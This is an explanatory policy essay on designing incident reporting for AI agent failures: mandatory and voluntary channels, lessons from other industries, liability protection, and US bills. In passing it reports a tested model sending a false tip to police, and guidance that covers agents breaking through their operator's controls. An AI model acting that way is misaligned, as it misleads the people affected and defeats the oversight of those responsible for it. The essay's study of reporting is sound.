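The policy goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, so a government that wants both may need two separate systems.

Measuring losses doesn't fit neatly under either goal. A statistician needs a loss figure from nearly everyone, but doesn't need to know who was at fault or read a candid account of what went wrong. The framework also covers institutions, not the contents of reports, so two systems could match on all seven choices even if only one recorded how much money was lost.

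### What nine industries learned

Wei and Heim drew their lessons from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care in the United States.

In these industries, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while neutral agencies are better suited to voluntary ones. Companies trust an agency more if it can't punish them. A regulator may also prefer not to ask for reports that would make its own work look bad. The National Transportation Safety Board has no power to regulate, and companies cooperate with its investigations partly to see the information.

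Mandatory systems usually cover only severe harm, and companies exploit vagueness about what counts. When carmakers were unsure which documents about safety defects they had to give the US regulator, some sent confusing answers or denied that the problems were related to safety. One of them later voluntarily recalled cars for the same problems. Several states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies did not report thefts even when the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies could dispute the meaning of the EU's "serious harm to property" far more easily than a rule about encryption.

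Voluntary systems can collect the milder events that mandatory rules leave out. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI authority that relied on voluntary reporting might receive very few reports, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Almost none of their employees belong to unions, which help to run some of aviation's voluntary programmes.

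A report is useful for learning only if somebody investigates it and then changes something. In large systems, local offices save effort by handling minor cases themselves and passing on the ones with wider lessons, as happens with pesticide poisonings and nuclear incidents. But this filtering removes the dull, cheap and repetitive failures needed to estimate losses. Local offices could keep those reports and still send the national office a count and a total cost.

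Having too many separate reporting systems also causes problems. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which are duplicates. The US Coast Guard runs a simpler system, in which people report pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea to one centre, and its staff pass each report to the right agency.

### Three channels under one standard

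The CSET report *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes that governments set up a mandatory reporting channel for organisations, a voluntary one for incidents that the mandatory rules don't cover, and a citizen channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. Reports from all three would go to an independent body outside the company involved.

The framework would be "federated", with one authority setting minimum requirements and other agencies adapting them to their own fields. Dixon and Frase draw on health care, where more than half of US states based their mandatory hospital reporting on the same list of serious events. Some states added or removed items or changed the definitions, and analysts then struggled to combine all the states' figures into a national total.

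They also want an independent agency to investigate major incidents, and tools that automatically record technical data, as flight recorders do. CSET followed up in January 2025 with a template covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the context. A report could include a sum of money under those headings, but none of them covers how much people used the system.

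Adding reporting channels brings in more cases. Wei and Heim describe how at least ten other systems supplement the main US system for reporting aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. The gain is modest, and it depends on someone noticing when two reports describe the same collision.

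Dixon and Frase do not specify which companies would have to report or which incidents would count. This matters a great deal for agents, because if only developers had to report, reporting the retailer's loss would still be voluntary.

### Fines for silence

Compulsory systems can collect far more reports than voluntary ones. In Dixon and Frase's comparison, New York's mandatory system for reporting hospital errors recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system was for death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, and New York's seems to have covered more. But that difference in coverage probably can't explain a 63-fold gap.

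The figures for cars are less convincing. Between 2016 and 2021, the US regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. It then recorded 522 crashes in the 23 months after it made reporting compulsory. But agencies don't investigate every crash they hear about, and the number of cars with these systems was growing.

A fine for not reporting an incident works only if someone might discover that it went unreported. When the inspector general checked US hospitals, they had reported only a third of the harmful events they were required to report. An authority could catch some deployers that don't report by comparing the reports it receives with insurers' claims or with complaints to vendors. Outside auditors could catch some developers that don't report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given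 frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

A duty to report can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a study that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report security breaches to state attorneys general. Companies may have become more careful because they knew they would have to disclose any breach.

### Protection from lawsuits

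Companies often say they don't report because they fear being sued, and Hoefer agrees that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't order the reports' release. But the physicians were only predicting their own behavior, and they have careers at stake in a way that a software company does not.

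Fear of lawsuits affects records as well as reports, because some firms document less so that a court has less to find. A rule that only requires firms to report what they know could therefore leave them knowing less, unless they also have to keep records.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection, or regulatory "good faith" credits, to firms that disclose near misses. A similar protection could cover a report that gives only the amount lost. If a retailer tells a statistics office that an agent cost it $80,000, a court could ignore that report without depriving anyone of evidence, since the traces, invoices and emails would still exist.

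### Secrecy and publicity

Confidentiality alone may not persuade companies to take part. The US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, which had worked well for pilots, and even had NASA run it, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. The share of railway workers covered may be well above 3%, because the count gives a short local line the same weight as a national carrier. Participation was still poor, and some of the companies later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

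Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies already have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, not customers' losses, and the institute found it unclear how the companies were using it.

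Secrecy can also protect bad products. Manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to hide defects from the public. If every report about agents stayed confidential, a retailer choosing between two agents couldn't find out that one's failures had cost its users ten times as much per task as the other's.

Publicity punishes companies that look for problems and admit them. Hoefer reports that a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police then criticised a delay of roughly two months. A developer that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and received no criticism.

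Requiring deployers to report would ease this conflict. If thousands of deployers reported their losses from a vendor's agent, an authority could publish the total for that agent without naming any of them. The vendor's record would then depend much less on its own willingness to disclose failures. A vendor with only a few customers would need different treatment, since readers might guess which customer had suffered the loss.

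### Insurance, purchasing and whistleblowers

There is much less evidence on the remaining incentives. Insurance gives people a direct financial reason to report, but this is not always enough. In the Swedish study of work injuries, only 45% of the injuries in the government's register also appeared in the insurer's records. Some of the missing workers may not have qualified for a payment, and others may have thought a small claim wasn't worth the trouble. Companies also have little reason to tell an insurer about losses below the deductible.

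An insurer could write a reporting duty into its policies. The policy might require customers to list every loss above $1,000 caused by an AI agent, whether or not they could claim for it, and to state how many tasks the agent had performed. Customers who broke the rule would risk losing their cover. Insurers would learn a lot from this, but only about firms that bought such policies, and some firms would avoid insurers that asked too many questions.

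Large buyers can impose similar terms. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda in 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. It is hard to tell how well such terms work. US hospitals offer a rough comparison, since they failed to report harm even though the federal agency that was supposed to receive some of the reports also pays for Medicare patients' care. If hospitals ignore such an important customer's rules, a software vendor might ignore a contract clause. A buyer would have more success if it withheld the final payment until it received the figures.

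Whistleblower protection helps when an employee knows about a failure and the company hides it. Fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons individuals don't report, and Wei and Heim found that it persists even in anonymous systems. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, but not the retailer's employees, and there is no data yet on whether the protection works. Whistleblowing is also better suited to revealing a large cover-up than to providing a steady count of $500 mistakes.

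### The proposals before Congress

The main bills in Congress are about frontier developers. In June, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that one draft would not directly cover most deployers. A House bill introduced the same week would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Because a capability is something a model could do, those reports would not include losses. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, mentions a measure that would combine incident reporting with outside audits of developers, but none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

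The bipartisan SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the industry's SAFE exchange, would go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory incident reporting by frontier labs, with civil penalties for violations. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills aimed at advanced models, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act.

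Hashim and colleagues add that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Liability gives victims a strong reason to add up their losses, because they have to prove those losses to get compensation. But it makes a company's report look like a confession, especially if the penalty could be criminal.

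The federal government also has a voluntary scheme. Hoefer writes that three agencies, including NIST, published guidance in October with channels for reporting incidents and near misses. The guidance applies to the training and evaluation of advanced agents, and it covers cases in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. It would not cover an agent deleting a retailer's orders during ordinary work.

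None of these proposals seems to require deployers to report ordinary losses, or anyone to file regular totals. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* comes closer, as it proposes extending the EU's Article 73 to all types of incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that the vast majority of the world's AI deployments are outside any incident reporting framework. States could act first, because none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

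### Totals in place of single reports

One objection to requiring deployers to report is that it would create too much paperwork. Suppose 50,000 companies each have 40 small losses from agents in a year. If they reported every loss separately, they would file two million reports and, at half an hour each, spend a million hours on them. An agency whose staff spent five minutes on each report would need about 100 full-time readers, and most of the reports would be trivial.

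Suppose each company instead filed one return a year, giving the number of losses, the gross total and the largest single loss. If that took two hours, the 50,000 companies would spend a total of 100,000 hours, and software could add up the figures. Companies would still have to note each loss when it happened, or they would be guessing at the end of the year, as pilots did when NASA asked how much they had flown.

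Even two hours may be too much for a shop with three employees. A statistics office could survey a random sample of small firms and exempt the rest, as the EU exempts the smallest financial firms. If 2,000 of 100,000 small firms took part and reported a total of $300,000 in losses, the estimate for all of them would be $15 million. That estimate would be fragile, because one more $300,000 loss in the sample would double it.

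Vendors would file a separate return stating how many tasks their agents had performed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. An authority could divide the losses deployers reported from an agent by the number of tasks it performed to get the average loss per task. The vendor would have to leave out tasks performed for firms exempt from reporting, because the reported losses would not include theirs.

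Engineers can't learn what caused the failures from a company's total cost, and the company could quietly understate it. An authority would still need separate reports on the largest losses, with enough evidence to check them. It would also have to word the form carefully, since many EU financial firms seem to have left staff time out of their reported costs. Asking for hours of repair work as well as money would make staff time harder to leave out.
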